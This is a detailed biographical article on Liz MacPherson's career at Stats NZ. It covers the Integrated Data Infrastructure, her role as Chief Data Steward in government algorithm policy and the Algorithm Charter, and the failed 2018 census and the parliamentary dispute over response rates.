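# Liz MacPherson: career of New Zealand's Government Statistician and first Chief Data Steward

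## Early posts and the first years as Government Statistician, to 2017

Elizabeth (Liz) MacPherson is a New Zealand public servant. From August 2013 to December 2019 she was Government Statistician, the statutory officer responsible for official statistics, and chief executive of Stats NZ (formally Statistics New Zealand), the national statistics agency. In 2017 she also became the first Government Chief Data Steward, a role leading work on data across government. According to the career table in BusinessDesk's *Liz MacPherson*, she became president of the Institute of Public Administration New Zealand, a professional body for public servants, in February 2020. In April 2020 she joined the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the regulator that administers the Privacy Act. The office announced her appointment as an assistant commissioner in *Liz MacPherson to join OPC* (2020), and she later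 became Deputy Privacy Commissioner.

### The agency and the office

Stats NZ is the government department that takes the census, surveys households and businesses, and publishes figures such as gross domestic product and the consumer price index. In MacPherson's time it worked under the Statistics Act 1975. Under that Act, official statistics were meant to inform decisions by government, local authorities and businesses, and to help the public understand economic and social matters. The agency could require answers on many subjects, including health, housing, wages, prices and crime.

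The Act split control between the Government Statistician and the Minister of Statistics. No department could start a survey or substantially alter one without the minister's written approval, unless the minister had waived the rule. The minister could also direct the Statistician to begin or stop collecting particular statistics. The Statistician had to obey, but could make public "without comment" the fact that the minister had given the direction. The Statistician had "sole responsibility" for the procedures used to produce statistics and for the extent, form and timing of their release.

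In the Cabinet paper *Data and Statistics Legislation Paper 2 Official Statistics System*, Stats NZ described this independence as an internationally agreed principle that any new law should keep. The Data and Statistics Act 2022, which replaced the 1975 Act, provides for it.

The Statistician had weaker powers over other departments. She could set standard definitions, review their statistics and advise on their surveys. Officials preparing the replacement law wrote in a disclosure statement that the Statistician had only "limited tools" to identify and prioritise data across government (Parliamentary Counsel Office, 2021).

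As Government Statistician, MacPherson was also the head of a department, and her employer in that role was the State Services Commissioner, called the Public Service Commissioner since 2020. The Commissioner appointed the heads of government departments, and the State Sector Act 1988 also provided for reviewing their performance and removing them from office. The Commissioner could dismiss a department head with the government's agreement, but ministers could not do so themselves. MacPherson therefore answered to a minister on what to collect and to the Commissioner on how well she ran the department, but took orders from neither on statistical method.

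### Career before 2013

MacPherson has a BA in geography and English and a first-class MA in English, according to the biography that McClintock (2019) posted online. Her public service career began in about 1989. This date is inferred from *New Statistics New Zealand Chief Executive appointed* (2013), a June announcement on the news site Scoop in which the Commissioner credited her with 24 years' experience. McClintock's biography also lists the Department of Labour and the Ministry of Education among her employers, but gives no dates or job titles, and the 1990s are the least documented part of her career.

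MacPherson's first firmly dated post is General Manager of the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, a smaller ministry within the Ministry of Economic Development. Geoff Dangerfield, the larger ministry's chief executive, named her to the post on 19 April 2002, when she was a manager in the Department of Labour's market policy group. According to his statement, *Senior Management Appointments At The Ministry Of Economic Development* (2002) on Scoop, she would be responsible for managing the consumer ministry and for the quality of its policy advice and services, and would join the wider ministry's senior management team. He cited her "considerable experience of working with the community to advance government goals".

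The work there was partly policy and partly regulation. In a submission to an Australian inquiry, *Australian and New Zealand Competition and Consumer Protection Regimes* (2004), the Ministry of Consumer Affairs said that it administered the Fair Trading Act and the Consumer Guarantees Act but enforced neither. It enforced weights and measures law and investigated some unsafe products. The ministry reviewed its functions in 2002 and 2003, soon after MacPherson's appointment, and concluded that its main job was to promote accurate information between suppliers and consumers so that people could "transact with confidence". The submission gives the ministry's position, not MacPherson's own views, so it does not show that her later argument about data and trust began there.

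By May 2006 MacPherson was one of six deputy secretaries at the Ministry of Economic Development, the rank below chief executive. The organisation chart in the ministry's *Statement of Intent 2006* (2006) lists her among the heads of three branches: consumer affairs, organisational development and support, and industry and regional development. The ministry served nine ministerial portfolios and forecast expenses of about $108 million for the coming year. According to the Commissioner's 2013 announcement, she had held "a number of Deputy Secretary roles" there since 2002, though her title on arrival was General Manager.

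Her spells as acting chief executive are harder to date. The Commissioner mentioned two, one at the Ministry of Economic Development and one at the former Department of Labour after it had become part of a larger ministry. The first was most likely between April and June 2012. On 26 April, the Commissioner gave David Smol, the Ministry of Economic Development's chief executive, the job of setting up the new Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), and someone else was to take over his old duties until 30 June. The announcement, *New Agency Acting Chief Executive Announced* (2012) on Scoop, does not name that person, so placing MacPherson there is an inference. The first spell cannot have been in June 2008, because Smol was acting head that month before his permanent appointment, as Scoop's *Appointment of Chief Executive of Ministry of Economic Development* (2008) shows.

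MacPherson's last post before Stats NZ was Deputy Chief Executive for Strategy and Governance at MBIE, which opened on 1 July 2012 as a merger of four agencies covering economic development, science, labour and building. She oversaw the government's Business Growth Agenda, the Crown-Māori economic development strategy, and the ministry's part in Canterbury's economic recovery after the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. The Canterbury work is the best documented. In December 2012 ministers launched a programme of 20 priority projects that MBIE had developed with the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Authority (Scoop, *Economic recovery programme launched*, 2012), but the programme does not show which decisions were hers. Most records of her career before 2013 likewise give her titles and portfolios but few of her individual decisions.

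### The 2013 appointment

Iain Rennie, then State Services Commissioner, announced MacPherson's appointment to Stats NZ on 18 June 2013. Her five-year term began on 26 August 2013, and the *New Zealand Gazette* (2013) gave its end date as 25 August 2018. She succeeded Geoff Bascand, who had left in May to become a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, according to BusinessDesk's *Liz MacPherson named chief statistician, replacing Bascand*. The post was vacant for about three months, during which the 1975 Act allowed a Deputy Government Statistician to exercise all of its statutory powers.

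Rennie's reasons for the appointment were managerial and did not include statistical training. He praised her leadership and her record of using data and research to make decisions, and he expected her strategic abilities to help the agency through Statistics 2020, a modernisation programme already under way. According to the Public Service Commission's *Official Information Request* (2023), the Commission has routinely released the papers behind such appointments only since 2018, so the press statement has to serve as the explanation for the 2013 appointment.

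MacPherson was the first woman to hold the office and the second person in it who was not a statistician, as Morrison reported in *MacPherson aims to unleash the power of data at Stats NZ*, a BusinessDesk interview of September 2018. The first non-statistician, Bascand, was an economist by training who had served as a Deputy Government Statistician before taking the top job, whereas MacPherson came from outside the agency. The law made her solely responsible for statistical methods, but in practice she would have to rely on specialists for technical judgement. The other half of the post was running a department, which employed more than 900 people by 2018, and she had long experience of that kind of work.

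When MacPherson took the job, someone told her that she was "already a statistic", she recalled in CIO New Zealand's *Stats NZ CEO Liz MacPherson* (2017), which drew on an interview and a speech she had just given to data analysts in Wellington. She did not want being first to be her "sole legacy", and hoped people would describe Stats NZ as a customer-focused organisation that added value.

### From statistics to data

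MacPherson wanted Stats NZ to supply data as well as publish statistics based on it. She told Morrison that in the "very old days" the agency had been like "Fortress Statistics", with a clear view of what robust official figures required. It had once treated the underlying data only as an ingredient of its published figures, but now regarded the data as "a product in its own right" and as a service.

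In 2017 she compared government data to an iceberg. The data people could already get, often as reports, was above the waterline, and data that was harder to reach was below it. She wanted government to move from closed to shared and then to open data, "by design". By open data she meant files published online in machine-readable form, so that programs could use them directly. She said New Zealand was already among the ten most open countries for data but could do better.

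Surveys were becoming harder to run because people and businesses answered them less readily, so MacPherson expected Stats NZ to do more of what she called "data sourcing", obtaining information that other bodies already held. This included administrative data, the records agencies build up by running their services. She also wanted staff who could combine statistics with computer science and explain the results. Stats NZ signed an agreement with its Dutch counterpart on gathering and using data, and looked at how companies such as Google and Amazon organised themselves.

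Her aims for the agency are easier to establish than her effect on it. Statistics 2020 predated her, and the shift towards data was international; the OECD had added "data" to the name of its statistics directorate. Most of the evidence for a transformation comes from her own interviews. By September 2018, however, Stats NZ had added reporting on the environment, regional economic output and property sales to overseas buyers, and was developing a measure of wellbeing. It was also starting to count services such as Uber and Airbnb in its economic data. She singled out waste as a remaining gap.

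Money was a constraint, although the 2018 Budget gave the agency $7.3 million and it also received $6.1 million a year to improve the measurement of child poverty. MacPherson told Morrison that "we tend to fly under the radar," and she complained that New Zealand's department-by-department funding made it difficult to bid for work that benefited the whole system.

### The Integrated Data Infrastructure

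Her main example of the new approach was the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a research database that links records about people and households from government agencies, Stats NZ's own surveys, the 2013 census and non-government organisations. One agency may have records of who took a course, and another may have records of what people later earned. Linking these records lets a researcher compare the later earnings of thousands of people who did and did not take the course. MacPherson described this as seeing "the impact of life experience on life outcomes".

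In May 2017 the IDI held more than 166 billion facts in 1.22 terabytes of storage, figures that CIO New Zealand attributed to Stats NZ. That is a little over seven bytes per fact. Unless the storage was heavily compressed, each "fact" must have been something like a single date or code, and the count makes the database sound larger than it was.

Her examples of its use included an app showing students what a course would cost and how long it would take, and research on cardiovascular risk and mental health. She considered the data critical to the work of the justice and social development ministries. Some charities were adding their own records to learn what became of their clients. She was pitching to a conference of potential users when she claimed there was "nothing like it elsewhere globally", and she offered no comparison to support the claim.

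Stats NZ controlled access through a model known as the "five safes", five conditions that all had to hold before a researcher could use the data:

1. Safe people: the researcher had to pass referee checks.
2. Safe projects: the work had to have a statistical purpose and be in the public interest.
3. Safe settings: in the standard model, researchers work only in a controlled environment.
4. Safe data: again in the standard model, the data holder first removes details that directly identify people.
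5. Safe outputs: the results could not contain anything that identified a person.

MacPherson discussed the first, second and fifth of these in her 2017 interview. Each condition makes up for a weakness in another. Removing names, for instance, does not make a detailed life history anonymous, so the checks on the researcher and on the results still matter. None of the five requires the consent of the people in the database. The model protects them by limiting who sees the records and what leaves the system.

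MacPherson also wanted to speed up access, and suggested using technology to confirm who a researcher was and what level of data they could see. She acknowledged a "tension" between wider access and safekeeping, and made "no apology" for the effort that went into safekeeping.

### The argument from trust

"Data, unlike gold, is a renewable resource," MacPherson said in 2017, but it would last only if the agency kept the trust of the people who supplied it. Data has value only when someone uses it, but people and organisations also have to keep supplying it. Their willingness depends on how the agency uses the data it already has and on whether they feel they get something back. On this view, safeguards help make wide use possible, and an agency that skimped on them to move faster would eventually have less data to work with.

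By 2018 MacPherson was comparing Stats NZ with Britain's statistics office, which had just gained legal power to demand data from public bodies and some businesses. Stats NZ had brought together data from other government agencies without such a law, which she attributed to the high level of trust in it. Morrison reported that the IDI had never had a breach of personal information.

This is better evidence of trust between agencies than of trust among the public. A department can willingly hand over records about people who do not know that the IDI exists. In MacPherson's own example from health care, by contrast, individuals in Canterbury had agreed to share their information with health providers so that emergency staff could see what medication a patient was taking. A clean security record does not establish public trust either, since people may object to a use of their data even if it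 is secure. Stats NZ later acknowledged part of the problem in its *Data and Statistics Legislation Paper Regulatory Impact Assessment*, which found that the 1975 Act was "not appropriately transparent" about access to data for research.

She did not propose to rely on trust alone. She already had the power to compel answers to surveys, and extending it to privately held data was being considered as part of the planned overhaul of the 1975 Act. She worried about a sudden "collapse in the coalition of the willing", which would leave the agency unable to produce information the country needed. She wanted to ask New Zealanders how they felt about such a power, and then write "a Kiwi version" of what other countries had done. When she gave that interview, she had just begun a second term, due to run to August 2021.

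## How the Chief Data Steward's role came to cover algorithms, 2017 to 2020

MacPherson had been Government Chief Data Steward for more than a year when she gave that interview in September 2018. The title made her the functional leader for data, meaning a department head who also leads one subject across government. The head of MBIE was the functional leader for procurement, and the head of the Department of Internal Affairs led on digital services as Government Chief Digital Officer.

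The case for functional leadership was mostly about cost. Chief executives had been choosing suppliers, offices and computer systems to suit their own agencies, and so missed savings they could have made together. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Data leadership*, a functional leader has to win agreement from many chief executives, each of whom remains responsible for their own organisation's data. The office published the paper before the Chief Data Steward had any power to give orders. Many of the officials the office interviewed liked the idea of functional leaders, but they were confused about who did what and doubted that the leaders could remove barriers across the whole system. The roles had begun with broad objectives and "little detail" about how to meet them.

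### The 2017 designation

The State Services Commissioner gave MacPherson the role in mid-2017, but Stats NZ's documents differ by a month on the date. In its *Annual Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2017* (2017), Stats NZ said the Commissioner had delegated the role to her late in the financial year and dated the confirmation to June. Its *Data Strategy and Roadmap* (2018) and a later overview both give July. The Commissioner may have decided in June that she would start in July, when the new financial year began.

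According to the annual report, MacPherson was to provide technical standards and infrastructure for government data, with priority for the economic and natural resource sectors, and to help agencies design, manage and use their data. Nothing in the job description concerned algorithms. The government provided $2.3 million over three years for advice, standards and a data strategy.

Mark Sowden, who later succeeded MacPherson, was the deputy chief executive responsible for "designing, establishing, and running" the Chief Data Steward role from February 2017 to June 2019, according to Scoop's *New Government Statistician Mark Sowden starts today* (2020). MacPherson held the title and was accountable for the work, but the record seldom shows which decisions were hers and which were his.

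One government progress report dates MacPherson's appointment as Chief Data Steward to a Cabinet decision of September 2018. The next report in the series, Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *Commitment 9 progress report* (2019), dates her designation by the Commissioner to 2017, with Cabinet acting in September 2018. The Cabinet papers support the second account. In the Office of the Minister of Statistics' *Strengthening Data Leadership Across Government to Enable More Effective Public Services*, the minister, James Shaw, told his colleagues that the Commissioner had established the role in 2017 and that the head of Stats NZ filled it, and he asked them to give it more powers.

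### The principles and the stocktake

The Chief Data Steward's work first covered algorithms in May 2018, when MacPherson and the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards, jointly issued six principles on how government should handle data and analytics. MacPherson and Edwards asked agencies to deliver a clear public benefit, be transparent, understand the limits of their methods, keep human oversight, use data fit for the purpose, and remember the people behind the data. The principles came from the two offices' review of predictive risk modelling, which uses past records to estimate, for example, how likely a person is to reoffend or need help.

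The principles were guidance, and Edwards wanted legislation as well. Edwards (2018) told a data forum that July, in *Panel Presentation by the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards*, that New Zealand law had a gap on automated decisions. He had recommended adding a principle to the Privacy Bill, then before Parliament, to limit the harm such decisions could do and require "algorithmic transparency" in appropriate cases.

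Meanwhile, a controversy had broken out over deportations. In April 2018 RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported in *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers* that the immigration agency was modelling data on people who had overstayed their visas. The agency wanted to know which groups most often ran up hospital debts or committed crimes, so that it could sooner deport people who fitted the pattern. Alistair Murray, a manager there, said the team used the behaviour of earlier overstayers to predict what a person would probably do, and denied that this was racial profiling.

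The Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, had learned of the pilot from journalists. He suspended it on 9 April while officials checked that it was lawful. In RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018), he denied that it was a predictive tool and called it "a spreadsheet" in which staff ranked people. He also said the agency had assured him that it did not use race or nationality, although RNZ had initially reported that the data included ethnicity. Documents released later showed that one pilot scheme had targeted Indian students, according to RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018). The agency had scrapped the work by the time they were released in July.

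On 7 May, Shaw met Clare Curran, the Minister for Government Digital Services, and the ministers of justice and social development to discuss data issues, including agencies' growing use of algorithms. A week later, a briefing from MacPherson and Colin MacDonald, then Chief Digital Officer, proposed a stocktake. The officials' main reason was that government had no central record of these algorithms or of the decisions they supported. They also listed current related work, including a consultation on personal information in social services and a report on artificial intelligence by an industry forum. The released text of the briefing, data.govt.nz's *Review of Government Algorithms* (2018), does not mention Immigration New Zealand, although the timing is consistent with the immigration story having caused the review.

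Ministers gave similarly general reasons when they announced the review on 23 May. Curran and Shaw (2018), in *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake*, cited public interest in artificial intelligence and new European data protection rules due to take effect that week. Their examples of government algorithms were for organ transplants and road safety. The immigration affair probably made the review more urgent, but none of these documents names it as the cause. Edwards told RNZ in *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018) that his office was already researching predictive modelling when the story broke and had not known about the pilot, so the affair did not prompt the work on the principles.

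The ministers commissioned the review, but the proposal for it carried MacPherson's name. This is the clearest evidence that she helped bring algorithms into the role.

### The Cabinet decision of September 2018

The review was still unpublished when a Cabinet committee strengthened the role on 4 September 2018. The minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Strengthening Data Leadership Across Government* (2018), records two new powers. The Chief Data Steward could now:

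1. set mandatory standards and guidelines for how agencies collect, manage and use data; and
2. direct agencies to adopt common data capabilities, such as shared tools, systems for linking records or platforms for exchanging them, subject to an opt-out process.

The formal opt-out applied only to the shared capabilities. An agency that could not meet a mandatory standard would have to ask for an exception or more time. A group of department heads would decide these requests together, and ministers would settle the few on which the group could not agree.

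Shaw told Cabinet that agencies recorded the same facts in different ways, which made it hard to share or combine their data. For a person's name, an agency might record a given name, an official name or the name they were known by. An early check had found more than 100 commonly collected variables that officials could reduce to 20. Standards for official name, street address and location were ready to issue.

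The mandate covered government departments and departmental agencies. It left out Crown entities (public bodies that stand apart from the departments), the Defence Force, the Police and the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts legislation. Other functional leaders had authority over those bodies. Shaw proposed to reconsider the exclusions once the role was better established. They mattered particularly for algorithms because the Police used a tool that estimated whether a family violence offender would commit another such crime within two years, and the Accident Compensation Corporation, a Crown entity that insures everyone in the country against injury, was developing one to approve claims automatically.

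Cabinet gave the Chief Data Steward no specific power over algorithms. Shaw's paper mentioned them as a reason for common data practices, and cited the work on algorithm transparency as an example of a new issue that made delay risky, but the minute does not mention them. A power to set standards for the "use" of data could perhaps have covered rules about algorithms, but the following year officials advised that a compulsory plan for algorithms would need Cabinet's agreement. MacPherson's agency, Stats NZ, preferred persuasion even for ordinary data standards. In *Empowering agencies to use data more effectively* (2019), it mentioned the mandate and then described agencies as adopting approved standards "voluntarily".

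### What the review found

The offices of MacPherson and the Chief Digital Officer published the *Algorithm assessment report* in October 2018. Fourteen agencies had answered a standard set of questions in June and July, and the report summarised what they said about themselves and compared it with the six principles. It concentrated on operational algorithms, which make or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. It gave less attention to algorithms used for research and to simple business rules, such as a formula for calculating pay.

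One operational tool planned school bus routes. Another identified school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment, using information such as whether their parents received a benefit. The Department of Corrections calculated the chance that an offender would be reconvicted and imprisoned again within five years. This score did not use ethnicity. It could influence a prisoner's security classification and release on parole, alongside the judgement of probation officers and psychologists. The children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, reported using no operational algorithms.

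The review's most reassuring finding was that people made almost all significant decisions. According to the report, no agency had described a computer making a significant decision against someone without human oversight. But the report also noted that Inland Revenue could automatically take money from a person's wages or bank account for debts such as child support. The law allowed this, and the person had a chance to settle beforehand and to seek a review afterwards. These are real safeguards, but they do not mean that an official made the decision.

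The review also found that three-quarters of the agencies described their algorithms online, but the descriptions were often technical and hard to find. Only a minority had a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations while developing it. None of the material they supplied mentioned seeking the views of the people the algorithm would affect. Few agencies reported regularly reviewing algorithms already in use to see whether they worked as intended or did harm.

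The lack of regular reviews is the most serious of these weaknesses. An algorithm can pass every check at the start and still go wrong later, as the population or the data changes. The lack of reviews also limits what the survey could establish, since agencies can't report harmful effects they never looked for. The finding that every algorithm served a "clear public benefit" is weak for the same reason, because it rested largely on what each tool was meant to do.

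The immigration pilot shows another limit of the method. The report's list for Immigration New Zealand includes identity matching, visa risk assessment and passenger screening, but not the overstayer work, which the agency had dropped before the report came out. A spreadsheet that ranked people for deportation, however simple, would have met the definition of an operational algorithm. James Maclaurin (2018), a University of Otago professor who worked on AI policy, welcomed the information but said a list is "very different from an audit".

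The recommendations, which closely followed the findings, were that agencies should consider formal policies on the balance between human and automated decisions, involve the people affected, and build privacy, ethics and human rights into development and purchasing. Agencies should also explain in plain language how algorithms inform significant decisions, review those algorithms regularly, and consider Māori perspectives through a partnership based on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the Crown. Government could support agencies by setting up a centre of excellence and giving them access to outside experts. Most of these recommendations were for "consideration", with no deadlines and nobody to enforce them.

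In the media release, Scoop's *Algorithms improve government policies and services* (2018), MacPherson praised what algorithms were doing for policy and services. She said New Zealand had "robust systems and principles" for using data safely, but that government had to keep its focus on people as techniques grew more sophisticated. The release listed regular review among the recommendations, but her quoted remarks did not directly address the finding that few agencies were doing it. Her reference to robust systems fits poorly with that finding, although her admission that agencies had room to improve ("There's plenty of scope to lift our game") is consistent with it.

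### The 2019 options

Ministers discussed the report on 31 October 2018 and asked the two chief officers to prepare a proposal for Cabinet. Agencies saw a draft options briefing in late May 2019. data.govt.nz's *Responding to the Algorithm Assessment report* (2019) lists Adrienne Moor, a senior policy manager, as the official at its foot, so it is better evidence of the advice from MacPherson's office than of MacPherson's personal view.

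*Commissioning the work*, which the government later published on data.govt.nz, set out four options for Shaw. Agencies could keep responding to the review independently. Ministers could require departments to carry out an action plan tied to each recommendation, perhaps starting with the algorithms that most affected individuals. Agencies could sign a voluntary charter. Or government could invest in the skills and ethics of its data analysts, possibly with a professional body for them.

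Officials scored each option from 0 to 3 on four criteria, for a maximum of 12: fit with the review's recommendations, immediate resource implications, fit with the government's data priorities, and value as a foundation for the data system. The last two columns below are recalculated from the published scores.

| Option | Official total | Without the resource score | With the resource score reversed |
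|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mandated action plan | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Voluntary charter | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Capacity building | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The resource score appears to be reversed. Officials explained that agencies could not afford an expensive response, so cheaper options should have scored higher. Instead, the action plan, which they said needed high resources, got 3 points, the charter got 1, and the status quo, which needed nothing extra, got 0. Officials seem to have scored each option's cost and added that to the scores for its merits. Without the resource score, the charter and the action plan tie on 7, one point behind capacity building. If low cost earns points instead, the charter and capacity building lead with 9 each.

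Officials recommended those two, with the charter first. They acknowledged that the action plan had scored higher than the charter, but said agencies had "limited appetite" for the plan. A corrected table would have supported their recommendation better than the published one, but it still would not have shown whether agencies would do what they had promised, because none of the four criteria measured that. Officials warned that a charter might have too little impact, that agencies might apply it unevenly, and that progress would be hard to monitor.

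The agencies had some good reasons to be reluctant. They had little money for the work, it was unclear which algorithms a compulsory plan would cover, and some of its actions might not have suited every agency. A charter could also cover Crown entities and even businesses, which were outside the Chief Data Steward's mandate. But some of the agencies that told officials their existing arrangements were good enough were ones whose practices the review had found inconsistent. Their preference was therefore a poor guide to how much supervision they needed, though it did show what they would readily accept.

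The briefing also considered a regulator for government use of artificial intelligence, which a report from the Law Foundation and the University of Otago had just recommended. Officials supported the idea in principle but deferred it, arguing that government should first gain experience and evidence on which to base regulation. Because the charter was difficult to monitor, it was not an obvious way to gather that evidence.

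### The advisory group and the charter

The Data Ethics Advisory Group began in July 2019. It appears to be the body that officials had called the Advisory Group on Trusted Data in the briefing. That body would let agencies seek independent, expert advice, which almost all the agencies in the 2018 review had said would be useful. The arrangement depended on an agency recognising that it had a difficult question and choosing to ask.

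By December 2019, MacPherson's last month at Stats NZ, her office had also consulted the public on a draft Algorithm Charter, according to Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *National Action Plan 2018-2020*. The draft fitted on one page. The Living Library's *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies* reported that agencies would have to check decisions periodically for unintended bias, have their work peer-reviewed, and explain who was responsible for automated decisions and how to appeal to a human. The promised periodic checks addressed, in principle, the weakness the 2018 review had found.

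Shaw launched the final charter in July 2020, after MacPherson had resigned over the census and Sowden had taken her place. Shaw called New Zealand's government the first in the world to set such standards for public agencies. Twenty-one agencies signed at first, according to GovTech Review's *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter*. Each was to rate how likely its algorithms were to have an unintended effect and how serious that effect would be, and to apply the charter where both ratings were high. The charter deliberately left "algorithm" undefined because, according to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one. The law firm Buddle Findlay pointed out in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* that signatories would judge for themselves which tools the charter covered, and that no new authority would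 monitor them.

After a year the charter had 27 signatories and almost universal support, according to *Lessons learned one year on* by Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed it. But many agencies were unsure what counted as an algorithm, according to the review itself, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review*. The charter is still in use. Inland Revenue lists the charter's six commitments on its web page *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, but follows the Chief Digital Officer's guidance on artificial intelligence. That officer also leads the work programme set out in Digital.govt.nz's *Public Service AI Framework*, so much of the subject now falls outside the Chief Data Steward's role. Colin Lynch, who became Government Statistician in January 2026, is now Chief Data Steward, according to the Public Service Commission's *System leads*.

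## The 2018 census and her resignation

While MacPherson's office was working on algorithms, Stats NZ was also repairing the failed census of 6 March 2018. New Zealand holds a census every five years, and everyone in the country on census night must by law fill in a form. The results determine the number and boundaries of parliamentary electorates, including the Māori seats, and help to divide health funding among districts.

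### The digital-first design

In earlier censuses, field workers took paper forms to every household and came back to collect them. In 2013 people could also answer online, and about a third did. For 2018, Stats NZ planned to post most households a letter with an internet access code and let them complete the forms without help. Paper forms would be available mainly on request. Field workers would concentrate on places with poor mail service or a history of low response, and on households that had not answered. Administrative data would help direct the field workers' visits and fill gaps in the answers.

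Australia and Canada had already moved to similar models. Cabinet approved New Zealand's model in June 2014, ten months after MacPherson took office, with a budget of $118.9 million. Stats NZ was to deliver a census at least as good as the last one and cut the average cost by 5 percent over two census cycles. Savings from a smaller field force largely offset the cost of new computer systems. Stats NZ planned to use about 3,000 field workers, roughly 40 percent of the number in 2013.

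These details come from Stats NZ's *Report of the Independent Review of New Zealand's 2018 Census* (2019), which is also the main source for what went wrong. Murray Jack, a New Zealand management consultant, and Connie Graziadei, who had led Canada's 2016 census, wrote it.

### How the plan came apart

The computer systems were already late when an earthquake struck North Canterbury in November 2016. It damaged the agency's Wellington head office so badly that about 500 staff had to leave for good, and the agency's computer systems were out of action for about three months. "We were completely knocked out," MacPherson told Morrison in 2018.

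MacPherson and the census team considered postponing the census, as the agency had done after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, but judged they could keep to the date. This is one of the few decisions Jack and Graziadei attributed to her personally. They found no mention of it in the minutes of the Investment Board, the senior committee she chaired. Stats NZ asked for another $5 million. Cabinet approved $2 million and invited the minister to report back by the end of October 2017 if the agency needed the rest, but Stats NZ never asked for it.

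The earthquake also delayed the final rehearsal from March to April 2017 and reduced its scope. The rehearsal tested the online form, the publicity and some kinds of field visit. It did not test all the systems together or the follow-up visits to households that had not replied.

MacPherson approved the census questions on 30 June 2017, on schedule but ten months later in the cycle than for the 2011 census. In August, field managers asked for 1.8 million packs of paper forms in English and 250,000 bilingual packs in English and Māori. The printer could not produce that many in time, and the final order was for 1.3 million and 53,000. Managers kept most of them for follow-up visits, partly because they feared the website might fail, as Australia's had on its census night in 2016.

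That left 94,000 packs for use before census day, only 4,800 of them bilingual. Managers then stopped including paper forms in "list-leave" visits, in which field workers record an address and leave census material there. People in those areas who could not go online had to phone for a form and wait for it to arrive by post. Distribution was as much of a problem as printing, because field workers delivered only 530,000 of the roughly 1.3 million packs held for follow-up and fewer than half of the early packs.

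During the collection, managers saw that responses were behind target. To reach every address by census day, they stopped field workers from trying to speak to residents on list-leave visits. But many of the areas visited this way had large Māori and Pacific populations, and residents now got a letter at the door without a form or an explanation.

Follow-up visits could not make up for this. Managers had cut the target for field staff from 3,000 to 2,300 after finding that they could post letters to more homes, and they recruited fewer than that. Follow-up needed about 1,500 people, but the number at work peaked at just over 900. In mid-April, managers stopped chasing households that had returned some forms but not others. From census day onwards, the agency's monitoring system had shown that too few individual forms were arriving, but managers were slow to react. According to Jack and Graziadei,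 they kept to their plan in the belief that the paper forms would come.

### Why there were several response rates

Stats NZ's first public figure was a response rate of about 90 percent. In Stats NZ's *2018 Census potential impacts of revised methodology*, the agency said it had at least some details for nine in ten people or more, down from 94.5 percent in 2013. When journalists asked about the fall of 4.5 percentage points, it replied that the figure was not yet reliable, according to The Spinoff's *Stats NZ under fire over 'very serious' shortfall in digital first census*. The figures it released in July 2019 were worse:

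| Group | 2013, full responses (%) | 2018, full responses (%) | 2018, including partial (%) | 2018 target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 92.2 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 94 |
| Māori | 88.5 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 92 |
| Pacific peoples | 88.3 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 92 |
| Asian | 91.7 | 81.7 | 87.8 | 92 |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 81.1 | 92 |

A full response here means the agency received a person's individual form. A partial response usually means someone listed the person on the household's form, perhaps with their age and sex, but no individual form arrived. The early figure of 90 percent included partial responses, so the comparable later figure is 87.5 percent.

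The opposition National Party (2019) accused Stats NZ of "quietly changing" its method to raise the response rate. Jack and Graziadei, who published both rates, said that the one including partial responses was closer to international practice. That rate was still 5.7 percentage points below the equivalent figure for 2013. Partial responses also lacked most of the information a census is meant to collect, such as a person's work, languages and education.

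The Māori response rate fell from nearly 89 percent to 68. Lack of publicity does not explain the fall, since 95 percent of Māori knew the census was coming. Stats NZ filled many of the gaps from other records. According to Newshub's *Only two-thirds of Māori filled out the census* (2019), the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga pointed out that these records supplied 23 percent of the Māori people in the final dataset but only 8 percent of the Europeans. MacPherson told Newshub that the census "clearly didn't work for Māori and Pasifika communities" and apologised.

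Other government records could often supply a person's age or ethnicity, but they could not replace the census question on iwi (tribal) affiliation. Stats NZ decided that its iwi data was too poor to publish as official statistics. Tahu Kukutai, a demographer and member of Te Mana Raraunga, told The Spinoff that the result was "an iwi data desert for the next five years". Iwi had used earlier census figures when negotiating Treaty of Waitangi settlements with the Crown.

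### Renewal, and the threat of contempt

MacPherson's first term ended on 25 August 2018, and the State Services Commission renewed it to August 2021. By then, Stats NZ had announced the low response to the census and postponed the first results from October 2018 to March 2019. In November it postponed them again, and they came out in September 2019.

In February 2019 and again on 3 April, Parliament's governance and administration committee asked MacPherson how many census responses were partial. She declined both times. She planned to publish the numbers at the end of April and said that without context they "would be open to misinterpretation", according to RNZ's *Chief statistician faces contempt of parliament over Census* (2019). The committee then used Parliament's standing orders to demand an answer by 10 April, and she could face proceedings for contempt of Parliament if she refused.

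On 9 April she wrote to the committee that about 240,000 people had responded only partially and roughly another 10 percent of the population had not taken part at all. RNZ's *Census numbers* (2019) reported that this meant almost 700,000 people, or one in seven, had not completed the census. By July the estimate was one in six. The National MP Nick Smith said getting information from the agency had been "like drawing teeth". James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, defended her and pointed to her legal independence over the timing of statistics.

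That independence protects official figures from political pressure, but the committee was asking how well a department had done its work. Jack and Graziadei later found no obstacle to publishing response rates throughout, with suitable warnings. They also said that long silences had left less informed people to fill the gap. Her concern about misinterpretation was reasonable, since people did confuse the various rates, but withholding the number increased suspicion.

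### What the independent review found

MacPherson had commissioned the review herself in October 2018. Its report was to go to her, with copies to the minister and the Commissioner. Stats NZ provided the review's support staff.

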